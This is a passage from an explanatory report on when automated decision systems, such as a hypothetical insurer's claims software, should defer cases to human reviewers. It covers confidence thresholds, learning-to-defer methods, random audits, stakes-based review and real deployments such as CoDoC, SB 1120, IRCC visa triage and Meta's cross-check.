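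Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) later found, in *The Margin Knows the Background*, that the effect depends on the data. They tested three models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds on land or water backgrounds that often don't match the kind of bird. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's two leading options. To judge whether the threshold was unfair to a group, they compared it with a reference that makes the same numbers of correct and wrong decisions but spreads them across groups at random.

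In five of six tests on Waterbirds, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the reference, for example 28.1% against 22.7%. On NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings, it was not clearly above the reference. Using the leading option's own score instead of the gap made coverage much more even on Waterbirds but raised the overall error rate by about two points. On NICO++, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by five to seven points. Because the results differed between datasets, an organisation has to check its own groups with its own cases.

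A group can also lose out by having low confidence scores. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferral can widen existing gaps when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little training data. Members of these groups get more human attention but also wait longer. Deferral rates don't always differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines software that tracks what pupils know and is set to defer about 20% of its predictions. The rate was 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, which the paper attributes to differences in difficulty.

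The insurer needs to compare the deferral rate and the selective risk across kinds of claim. Electric bike claims make up only 3% of the claims its software keeps, so the insurer would still meet an overall selective risk target of 2% even if the software decided 20% of the electric bike claims wrongly.

### Why retraining may not help

Many organisations use reviewers' decisions to retrain their systems. If the insurer does this, its software will learn from 500 low-confidence claims a day but no electric-bike claims. It may get better at the claims it already defers while still making the same 60 errors every day. This is selective feedback, in which the system's decisions determine which correct answers it can learn from.

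*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes investigators who contact a small number of cardholders each day about the riskiest transactions. The cardholders' answers then become training data. A fraud with a low risk score won't enter the data this way, although the cardholder may report it later.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why the model's confidence is of little use here. If nobody observes the outcomes for some kinds of cases, the model has to extrapolate from other kinds, and it may do so wrongly. Nobody can check whether its confidence is justified without those missing outcomes.

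The system's decision also affects which errors stay hidden. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that a shop gets no feedback on whether the transactions it blocks were fraudulent. The insurer, by contrast, often hears more about wrong refusals than wrong approvals, because customers may appeal a refused claim but few will complain about being paid too much. If the insurer counts only the errors it hears about, it may conclude that its software is too strict even if most of the errors are overpayments.

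### Looking beyond the confidence score

Rescaling the confidence scores rarely changes the order of the cases, so most of these errors keep their place in the ranking, as Rabanser and Papernot show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). Temperature scaling didn't even fix the calibration of the satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested. The team fitted it on clean images, as an organisation would have to do before an unexpected shift. At the middle level of cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

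Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A detector typically measures how far a new case's features lie from those of the training cases, and the system defers any case too far away. Lehmann and colleagues consider this more promising than using confidence scores but haven't tested whether it would improve deferral. It may work worst for encoders whose features barely change when the image does, and in their study those encoders tended to have the most confident errors. It also can't be expected to catch errors on familiar-looking cases, such as an X-ray with fluid and no tube. An electric bike may also look familiar if the insurer's claim form has a single box for "bicycle".

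The insurer could also run a second model and send reviewers the claims on which the two disagree. Suppose the second model also gets 20% of electric-bike claims wrong, but its errors are independent of the first model's. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, the models will disagree on 96 of the 300 claims, and reviewers who check those 96 will catch 48 of the first model's 60 errors. But if the second model learned from the same old claims and misses the same battery limit, the two will agree on all 300 and reviewers will catch none.

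In practice, models often make the same mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues tested an ensemble of five classifiers that all used the same encoder. Using the ensemble made the scores somewhat better calibrated at the middle level of cloud, but most of the overconfidence remained. For one encoder, it made calibration worse at the heaviest level.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues instead ran one model on two versions of each post, one of them in English, and sent the post to a reviewer if the results differed. For mixed-language posts, this cut the share of harmless posts flagged from 10.4% to 4.6% and the share of hateful posts allowed from 1.1% to 0.3%. The share of posts sent to reviewers rose from 29.7% to 35.5%. The test had an English original for every post, but a real platform would need to translate posts first. The team didn't measure the cost of translation or the errors it would introduce.

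Once an organisation knows about a gap, it can write a rule to cover it. For example, the insurer could send every electric-bike claim to a reviewer, whatever its score. Reviewers would find an error in one in 5 of these claims, compared with one in 17 in the middle band. However, they would have to review 800 claims a day instead of 500.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates such rules from data. It looks for groups that a model treats differently from otherwise similar people. In the paper's invented example, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but 40% of other people with one. When a case matches a rule, the method compares the decision with the outcomes of similar people in different groups. If the decision still looks unfair and the model was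 confident, the case goes to a reviewer. If the model was uncertain, the method reverses the unfair decision without review, on the assumption that it was probably wrong anyway.

Lenders and colleagues report that, among the decisions the model kept, this narrowed the gaps between groups in error rates and in how often people got the better outcome. The rules can cover only groups that are recorded in the data and large enough to show a pattern. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field for tests that usually compare a few broad groups and miss differences between smaller ones.

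### Checking a random sample

None of these methods reliably finds an error that nobody expected and that every model makes. Reviewing a random sample of the cases the system kept can find such errors, because each case has a known chance of selection regardless of its score. Banks call a version of this below-threshold testing.

Suppose the insurer checks 100 of the 9,800 kept claims each day. Each error it finds represents 98 in the full set, so finding about two a day implies roughly 190 undetected errors a day. Over ten days, the reviewers would check 1,000 claims and find about 19 errors. They would have found about 14 before the electric bikes arrived, and a difference of 5 could easily be chance. Sorting the sample by kind of claim makes the problem much clearer, because about 6 of the 31 electric-bike claims would be wrong, compared with 13 of the other 969. If the insurer received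 only 10 electric-bike claims a day, the sample would include about one every ten days, and the pattern could take many months to appear.

A random sample also gives the system new examples to learn from. *Active, Continual Fine Tuning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Reducing Annotation Efforts* (2018) notes that when a model selects its training examples, a poor early choice can distort later ones. Random selection is less likely to have this problem and can find kinds of cases that the model handles badly.

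Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, sampling some kinds of return more heavily than others. It separately audits returns likely to understate the tax due. It uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train the model that scores returns for risk.

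The team used past random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which returns to audit. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate of the total. Adding a few random audits removed much of the bias. The team also designed a method that favours risky returns but gives every return some chance of selection, then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. The insurer could do the same by checking a random 5% of its large claims and 0.5% of the rest, counting each error in a large claim as 20 errors and each error in the rest as 200. The estimate is right on average, but it varies more from one sample to the next because a single error among the smaller claims adds 200 to the total.

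Random checks burden the people whose cases are picked. The IRS goes through the tax returns it picks at random almost line by line, and critics object that it does this to taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. A random check of an insurance claim could be easier on the customer if the insurer pays first and reviews the file afterwards.

Reviewers also need to reach their own conclusions. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system in which a language model grades conversations between customers and AI agents. People grade a sample of the same conversations without seeing the model's grades, and more senior staff check some of the results. When the two sets of grades increasingly disagree, the company investigates both the model and the people, since either may have changed.

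## How can a system learn when a person would do better?

A confidence score does not show whether a reviewer would do better than the software. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

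Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains a system to choose between its own decision and a person's, using data on which cases each gets right.

### The loss and the best rule

Suppose x is what the system knows about a case, y is the right answer, h is the system's answer and m is the person's. The system sets r to 1 if it defers and to 0 if it decides the case itself. The loss on one case is then

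(1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × ([m ≠ y] + c).

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty for asking a person, c, is measured in errors, so c = 0.02 means that 50 reviews are as bad as one wrong decision.

Keeping a case has an expected loss of 1 minus the model's chance of being right. Deferring it has an expected loss of 1 minus the person's chance of being right, plus c. The system should therefore defer when

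P(person is right) − c > P(model is right).

Two cases with a cost of 0.02 show how this differs from a confidence threshold.

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Person's chance minus cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain model, weaker person | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | Keep |
| Confident model, stronger person | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Defer |

No confidence threshold can get both cases right, because any threshold high enough to defer the second case also defers the first.

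If the person is always right, learning to defer becomes Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues prove that this also holds when the person makes errors but has the same expected loss on every case. Learning to defer is useful when people are better at some cases than at others.

The insurer might have such a pattern. Suppose 200 of the 500 claims in its lowest band are disputes about who caused a crash, and reviewers do slightly worse on these than the software. Suppose the middle band also includes 200 repair claims that a reviewer can usually settle by phoning the garage.

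| Claims | Number a day | Errors if the software decides | Errors if reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash disputes (lowest band) | 200 | 80 | 90 |
| Other claims in the lowest band | 300 | 90 | 15 |
| Repair claims (middle band) | 200 | 20 | 2 |

Reviewing the whole lowest band cuts daily errors from 300 to 235. If the insurer leaves the crash disputes to the software and reviews the repair claims instead, errors fall to 207 with the same number of reviews, 500.

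### Estimating each side separately

The most direct way to apply the rule is to estimate the two chances separately and compare them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They trained one network to predict where their diagnostic software would make mistakes and another to predict where doctors would disagree, which they used as a sign of human error. The software then diagnosed the photographs on which it seemed to have the biggest advantage over doctors, and doctors diagnosed the rest.

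The team treated as correct the grades that several doctors had agreed on after discussing each photograph. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the software about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were the more reliable choice on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the gain came because the total number of doctors' opinions stayed the same, so the photographs that still went to doctors could each get more than one opinion.

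Ranking photographs by the software's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but by less. A ranking that used the true error rates, which no working system would know, did much better than either. The grades were real, but the doctors had given them earlier and never worked with the system.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, object that a model trained separately from the deferral rule is fitted to every case, including those a person will end up deciding. Suppose there are two groups of cases, a person handles the larger group perfectly, and the model is too simple to fit both. If the model is trained on all the cases, it may fit neither group well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group well, because the person will decide the larger one.

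### Adding a "defer" category

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more category. A network that sorts claims into "pay" and "refuse" gets a third output, which goes through softmax with the other two. The system defers when the "defer" output is at least as large as every other output.

The network can't easily learn by counting errors, because a tiny change to it usually changes none of its decisions and so gives no hint about which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute:

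−log p(right answer) − [m = y] × log p(defer).

The first term raises the output for the right answer. The second raises the output for "defer", but only on training cases that the person got right. On those cases the two terms compete, and the balance depends on how predictable the answer is and how often the person is right about similar cases.

Suppose q is the person's chance of being right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the "defer" output settles at q/(1 + q), and the output for each category settles at that category's probability divided by 1 + q. Comparing the outputs therefore compares the person's chance of being right with the model's. In the confident case above, "defer" gets 0.99/1.99, or about 0.50, and the leading category gets 0.90/1.99, or about 0.45, so the system defers. This version leaves out the cost of asking, but Mozannar and Sontag give a general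 version that includes it.

A substitute loss is "consistent" if minimising it leads to the best possible rule, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent and that an extension of Madras and colleagues' loss to many categories is not. In a test on CIFAR-10, the system trained with the extended loss never deferred. The model's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the person's stayed the same, so deferring offered no improvement.

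Consistency guarantees little when the model is simple or data is limited. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the two-group problem 200 times, and joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than comparing separate estimates. But they got this result only by changing the loss so that the model ignored every case the person got right, which made the loss inconsistent. With the consistent loss, the two methods did equally well.

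The consistent loss did better on CIFAR-10, where the simulated person knew five of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training with this loss reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate estimates, which require two networks to learn from the same small sample.

Combining a model with a fair reviewer can also make the results less fair. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, software for detecting abusive tweets wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was 3 points. When the system deferred by comparing separate confidence estimates, the gap for the whole system was 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

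### Correcting the estimate of human accuracy

The "defer" output can produce good decisions and still give a poor estimate of how often the person is right. If the output equals q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that the person is right, then dividing it by 1 minus itself gives q. An output of 0.50 gives a q of 1, meaning the person is always right. But softmax can produce any number up to 1, and an output of 0.60 gives a q of 1.5, which is impossible for a probability.

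Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated a person who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 categories and 20% of the time on the other five. The system's estimate of the person's accuracy was above 100% for 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. Even after they capped the estimate at 100%, it differed from the person's true accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

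They replaced the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each output. One output estimates whether the right answer is "pay", another whether it is "refuse", and a third whether the person will be right. Each passes through its own function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so a high value for one no longer forces the others down. The average gap fell to 3.0 points. The new loss is also consistent, and its accuracy was similar to or better than the old one's in tests on tweets, galaxies and skin lesions.

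As with confidence scores, calibration matters when the insurer subtracts a cost from the estimate or uses it to predict how many errors will remain after review.

### Adding a rule to a finished model

Many organisations buy their software and can't retrain it, but they can still train only the rule that chooses between the model and a person. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) calls this two-stage training. In single-stage training, the model and the rule are trained together.

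Madras and colleagues describe a simple two-stage method for yes-or-no decisions. The model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the system defers to a person when the score falls between two thresholds. To choose the thresholds, a developer needs only the model's scores, the person's decisions and the right answers.

Single-stage training lets the model specialise, which matters most when the model is small or the data are scarce. But the model may be weak on the cases it learned to leave to people. If the insurer's reviewers go on strike, a specialised model could do worse than an ordinary one, whereas a two-stage system can go back to using the original model for everything.

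### CoDoC

The best-known two-stage system in medicine is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Google DeepMind and Google Research developed with several healthcare organisations. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it needs three pieces of information about each past case:

- the diagnostic software's score, from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is disease)
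- the clinician's reading of the image
- whether the patient had the disease, according to a biopsy or other follow-up.

CoDoC estimates how accurate diagnostic software is compared with clinicians at each score the software gives. It accepts the software's decision where the software does better, usually at very low and very high scores, and defers to clinicians in between. It typically needs a few hundred training cases to make these estimates, and it can run on one computer. It doesn't use the images or need access to the software's inner workings.

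*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023) reports tests of CoDoC on past breast screening and tuberculosis cases. In UK breast screening, two clinicians usually read each scan, and a further review settles disagreements. Compared with that process, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives (healthy women whose scans were flagged) and missed the same share of cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%, because the software decided many cases alone.

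For tuberculosis, the team tested CoDoC with five commercial products that read chest X-rays. With three of them, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% compared with using either the software or clinicians alone, again without missing a larger share of cases. An organisation therefore can't assume a deferral rule will help with the product it has bought.

The study was retrospective. The team used clinicians' real readings to work out what would have happened if CoDoC had assigned the cases, but nobody used it to care for patients. Radiologists might read differently if they knew that the software had already removed the easiest scans. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that developers would need to study how clinicians interact with AI and validate the system in particular settings. There seems to have been no later prospective trial, in which CoDoC would choose cases for clinicians as patients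 arrived.

Because CoDoC uses only the score, it treats two scans with the same score alike, even if a radiologist would find one of them easy. It also can't catch a confident error if the software usually beats clinicians at that score. A system like this would miss the insurer's electric bike claims, since they make up only a small part of the claims scoring above 0.99.

### The shortage of human decisions

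All these methods need training cases for which the organisation knows both the person's decision and the right answer. Breast screening has unusually many such cases, because people read every scan and later tests reveal many of the cancers. The insurer's reviewers see only the lowest band of claims, so the insurer has no record of how well they would judge repair claims in the middle band. The random checks described earlier would help fill this gap.

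The right answers must also come from somewhere other than the reviewer. If the insurer treats every reviewer's decision as correct, reviewers will appear never to make mistakes in its data, and the system will learn only a confidence threshold.

When a system has few human decisions to learn from, a model can predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with 5,000 photographs that crowdworkers had labelled and 50,000 that had only the right answer. They trained a model to predict where a typical crowdworker would go wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the larger set. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a system using separate confidence estimates and about 95.2% for the crowdworker alone. The crowdworker was simulated using real people's labels.

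Reviewers also differ, and new ones join. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained one model to recognise an individual's strengths from a few past decisions. The model predicts whether that person would be right about other cases, and those predictions become training data for the deferral system. With about 50 labelled decisions per person, the system performed nearly as well as one trained on every person's full set of decisions. It also worked for people not in the training data.

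The ten people in this test were simulated, and their consistency suits the method. Each was always right about eight of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and always wrong about the other two. Real reviewers are seldom so consistent, and Ramgolam and colleagues warn that a few inconsistent decisions in the small starting set can do a lot of damage. The method also needs people who are accurate enough. When each simulated person knew only two categories, the system was 3.6 points less accurate than the software alone, and a system that ignored differences between people was 11.8 points less accurate.

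### Choosing among several experts

When there are several possible reviewers, the best rule is to give each case to the reviewer or software with the lowest expected loss, including the cost of asking. Limits on how many cases each reviewer can take complicate this rule, and a later section covers them.

Training such a system normally requires every expert's opinion on every training case. DeSalvo and colleagues' method requires at most one expert's opinion per case.

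1. Keep a set of possible routing rules that still fit the data reasonably well.
2. For each new training case, pick one expert at random.
3. See how much the remaining rules disagree about using that expert for the case. The more they disagree, the more likely the method is to ask for the expert's opinion.
4. Weight each opinion by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the tax audits.
5. Discard the rules that now fit poorly, and move on to the next case.

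On ten datasets, the method asked for fewer than 40% of the expert opinions and was about as accurate as with all of them. In the datasets with two experts, it asked for about 35–40%. Part of this reduction is automatic, because the method asks at most one of the two experts and so can never use more than half the opinions. The experts were simulated to be always right on one category and to guess on the rest.

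A system can also choose what information to give an expert. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose an expert and a source of advice together, before seeing the advice. For each expert, the best rule finds the source with the lowest expected loss plus fees, with "no advice" as an option. It then picks the expert with the lowest total.

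Suppose a general claims handler gets 20% of a certain kind of claim wrong, but only 5% with an engineer's report. A specialist gets 10% wrong, or 9% with the report. On a scale where a mistake costs 1, the specialist costs 0.04 per claim and the report costs 0.03. Without the report, the specialist is the better choice, with an expected total cost of 0.14 against the handler's 0.20. With the report, the handler's total falls to 0.08 and the specialist's rises to 0.16, so the insurer should buy the report and give it to the handler.

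Montreuil and colleagues prove that an obvious way to train a system to make both choices, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With a common type of loss, however, the method compares twice the square root of the product of each expert's two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the high penalty for advice that nobody would use.

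Their alternative starts with one expert who works without advice and whose results are known for every training case. It learns how often each other option fails when this expert is right and when this expert is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time when the expert is right and 60% of the time when the expert is wrong, and the expert is wrong 20% of the time, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. Training cases with no paid advice still help, because they show how often this expert is wrong. In tests on two datasets, the method had the lowest average loss at every advice fee the team tried. But it assumes that every expert can give a new answer with each piece of advice, which is easy to arrange for software and much harder for people.

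### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Most of this theory treats a reviewer's skill as fixed, although reviewers get tired and improve with practice. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, states that its analysis doesn't cover changes in experts' behaviour or missing human labels.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that adjusts to changes in a person's reliability. It combines the features of the current case with a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right. When the person seems less reliable, the system decides more cases itself.

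The team first simulated three people whose accuracy varied like that of three real crowdworkers labelling CIFAR-10 photographs. The new system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. They then replayed the crowdworkers' actual answers, 200 from each, and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the gain came from learning how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session. Without feedback on whether the person was right, the system lost at most 0.36 points. An insurer might therefore get much of the benefit by tracking how long a reviewer has been working. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

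Mou and colleagues also found gains with a simulated radiologist and simulated content moderators. They based the radiologist's accuracy on a published study of fatigue over the working week, but exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart. They have not tested the system with working clinicians or moderators. They point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a person has recovered, because it gets the person's results only on deferred cases. Occasionally sending the person an extra case would help. Employers could misuse a running record of each reviewer's mistakes to monitor staff.

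The deferral rule may change how accurate people are. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that three deferral methods sent people a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a chest X-ray dataset where the rarer class made up 3% of the training images, the methods deferred 38–48% of that class but about 10% of all images.

The team then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images that a deferral system had selected. Some people saw an even mix of two types of galaxy, while others saw mostly one type and were less accurate on that type. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that these people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and the participants were not expert reviewers. If the effect also occurs at work, a system that learned how accurate reviewers were on an ordinary mix of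 claims would overestimate their accuracy on the claims it sends them.

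## When should the stakes of a case send it to a person?

A confidence threshold treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the insurer's software has a 30% chance of being wrong about a windscreen claim, where a mistake would do 50 units of harm, and a 2% chance of being wrong about a claim for an operation, where a mistake would do 5,000. The expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm, is 15 for the windscreen and 100 for the operation. A threshold of 0.95 sends the windscreen claim (confidence 0.70) to a reviewer but not the operation claim (confidence 0.98).

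Chow's rule can handle this if the insurer enters a separate harm for each claim. If a review costs 5, a claim with a possible harm of 50 should go to a reviewer when confidence is below 0.90, and one with a possible harm of 5,000 should go when confidence is below 0.999. An insurer with a fixed number of reviews can instead rank claims by expected loss and review the highest first. If some reviews take much longer than others, it can rank claims by expected loss divided by review time.

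The ranking depends on small probabilities that are hard to estimate. If the software's real chance of error on the operation is 0.2% rather than 2%, the expected loss is 10 and the windscreen claim should go first. The insurer would have to check a few hundred similar claims to tell the two rates apart, and it may not receive that many in a year.

A simpler rule sends every claim above a certain amount to a person, whatever its score. The rule needs no probabilities, and it catches large errors that the software makes with high confidence. But most reviews will confirm decisions that were already right, and a claimant can split a large claim to stay under the limit.

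### What a reviewer can change

A review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the mistake and can correct it. Suppose reviewers would correct 90% of wrong decisions on windscreens, because the file includes a photograph, but only 10% of wrong decisions on operations, because the file lacks the surgeon's notes. Reviewing the windscreen claim then saves 13.5 units on average and reviewing the operation saves 10, so the windscreen claim should be reviewed first after all. The insurer might do even better by asking for the surgeon's notes.

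Reviewers can also do harm by overturning correct decisions. Suppose 98% of the decisions on operations are right, and reviewers who have the notes correct 90% of the wrong ones but overturn 1% of the right ones. If either kind of mistake does 5,000 units of harm, each review prevents 90 units on average and causes 49. If reviewers overturned 2% of the right decisions, the reviews would do slightly more harm than good.

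Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested how much the choice of ranking matters. Their September 2026 benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. The team put one of five types of error into each of half the answers. They assumed that reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, or 144, and compared two ways of choosing them. One ranked answers by the estimated chance that they were wrong. The other multiplied that estimate by how serious the type of error is and how easily someone could fix it.

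| Result with 144 reviews | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Share of wrong answers left uncorrected | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 360 | about 43 | about 102 |

The two rankings found almost the same number of wrong answers, but the second led to more than twice as many corrections. The near tie is partly due to the design. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, any ranking had to leave at least 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and both were at or close to that limit. The team also tested error rates of 5% to 30%, which are closer to ordinary use, and ranking by review value still left fewer errors uncorrected.

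The benchmark simulated repairs with a fixed rule instead of using human reviewers. The rule counted an error as corrected if the source data supplied a definite right answer, such as the true figure in a table. It never counted an answer as corrected if the answer overstated the scope of a finding or drew the wrong conclusion. A real reviewer could at least withhold such an answer, but the benchmark gave no credit for that.

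Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Park and colleagues gave a wrong conclusion three times the severity of a wrong number but only a fifth of the ease of repair, so at equal risk the wrong number went first. Reviewers would have seen nearly all the wrong numbers and none of the answers that overstated their scope. The severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed was about 12 percentage points higher than with the ranking by risk. An organisation that ranks cases this way therefore needs another way to handle serious errors that its reviewers can't fix.

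### Laboratory results that wait for a technician

Clinical laboratories have long used rules based on both the stakes and what a reviewer can do. In a practice called autoverification, software sends most blood test results straight to the doctor and holds back those that match a rule. Typical rules hold a result if the analyser reports a fault, the sample is in poor condition, the value is very different from the patient's last one, or almost no living person could have such a value.

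Some rules compare one result with another. Certain blood tubes contain a potassium salt that stops clotting by binding calcium. If some of that salt gets into the wrong sample, the analyser will report very high potassium and very low calcium. Either result alone could indicate a medical emergency, but the two together suggest contamination. A technician who sees both results can ask for a new sample, so the review is worth the delay.

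*Autoverification in a Core Clinical Chemistry Laboratory at an Academic Medical Center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes 13 years of using rules to release laboratory results automatically at one hospital. The share of results released this way rose from 40% to 99.5%. The rules still caught rare, impossible results, such as a sample with more albumin than total protein, which includes albumin. The 99.5% figure doesn't measure how many of the released results were wrong.

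By the end of that period, the software also released most critical values, which are results so abnormal that the patient may be in immediate danger. Such results are often correct, and holding them back delays treatment. The laboratory can phone the ward about a result without first holding it for a check. High stakes are a good reason to tell a person quickly, but they justify holding a case only if the check is likely to prevent more harm than the wait causes.

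### Software that may approve but not refuse

Another way to account for stakes is to let software approve cases but let only a person refuse them. This makes sense when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval. Suppose the insurer's software refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 daily claims, 120 of them wrongly, and 60 of those wrongful refusals are in the lowest confidence band. It pays the other 9,000 claims, 180 of them wrongly. If reviewers make no mistakes, the insurer's two options compare as follows.

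| | Review the 500 least confident decisions | Review all 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 60 | 0 |
| Wrongful payments that remain | 70 | 180 |
| All errors that remain | 130 | 180 |

Reviewing every refusal takes twice as many reviews and leaves more errors, but it can still be the better choice if wrongful refusals are expensive enough. If a review costs 5 and a wrongful payment costs 100, reviewing every refusal is cheaper overall once a wrongful refusal costs more than 225.

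California's SB 1120, a law of this kind for health insurers, took effect on 1 January 2025. *California clamps down on AI-based coverage denials*, published by Becker's, reports that a qualified clinician must now make any decision to deny, delay or change care based on whether the treatment is medically necessary. The law's sponsor, State Senator Josh Becker, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's medical history.

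The law may rule out automatic approvals as well as automatic denials. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) tells insurers that software must not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and that only a licensed professional may determine medical necessity at all. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the law as requiring a clinician to make every decision about medical necessity, including approvals. Software could still settle other questions under their reading, such as whether the patient's policy is active.

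The ban on delay could also apply if software approves easy requests in seconds while the rest wait days for a clinician. A patient in the slow queue might argue that the software had delayed their care, and the guidance doesn't specify how long a wait counts as a delay.

Canada's visa system is a clearer example. The immigration department (IRCC) began using software in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and extended it to all other countries in January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The software approves the eligibility part of straightforward applications. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible, which includes security and criminal checks, and makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* still described this arrangement in mid-2026.

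The software can give final approval to some applications for other permits without an officer, including some for an electronic travel authorisation and some under a temporary scheme for people from Ukraine.

If the software doesn't classify an application as routine, an officer assesses its eligibility. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a similar tool for visitors who want to extend their stay. The tool never refuses an application or recommends refusal, and officers approve most of the applications it passes to them.

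Even so, the sorting affects applicants. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who wait months or are refused often can't find out whether software sorted their case. Some rules in IRCC's tool for extended visits come from machine learning on past applications, so people whose circumstances rarely appear in those records may be more likely to be sent to the slower queue. To guard against this, IRCC says it reviews the visitor visa system for discriminatory effects.

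Wrongful approvals can also go unnoticed when approval is easy. In the insurer's case, the insurer would make 180 wrongful payments a day without review, and would need random checks to find out how many there were. Canada instead has an officer handle every visitor visa application, and the officer can overturn the software's finding on eligibility. This helps only if officers look at eligibility again, and permits that software approves outright get no such review.

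### Meta's lists of important accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends some cases to human reviewers partly because of who posted the content. In 2013 it started the program now called cross-check to avoid wrongly removing posts when a mistake would be especially damaging. Meta would usually remove an ordinary user's post if its systems judged that it broke the rules, but a post by someone on a cross-check list stayed up until people had reviewed it.

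About 660,000 users, pages, groups and other entities were on Meta's cross-check lists in October 2021, according to the company's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included politicians, publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account.

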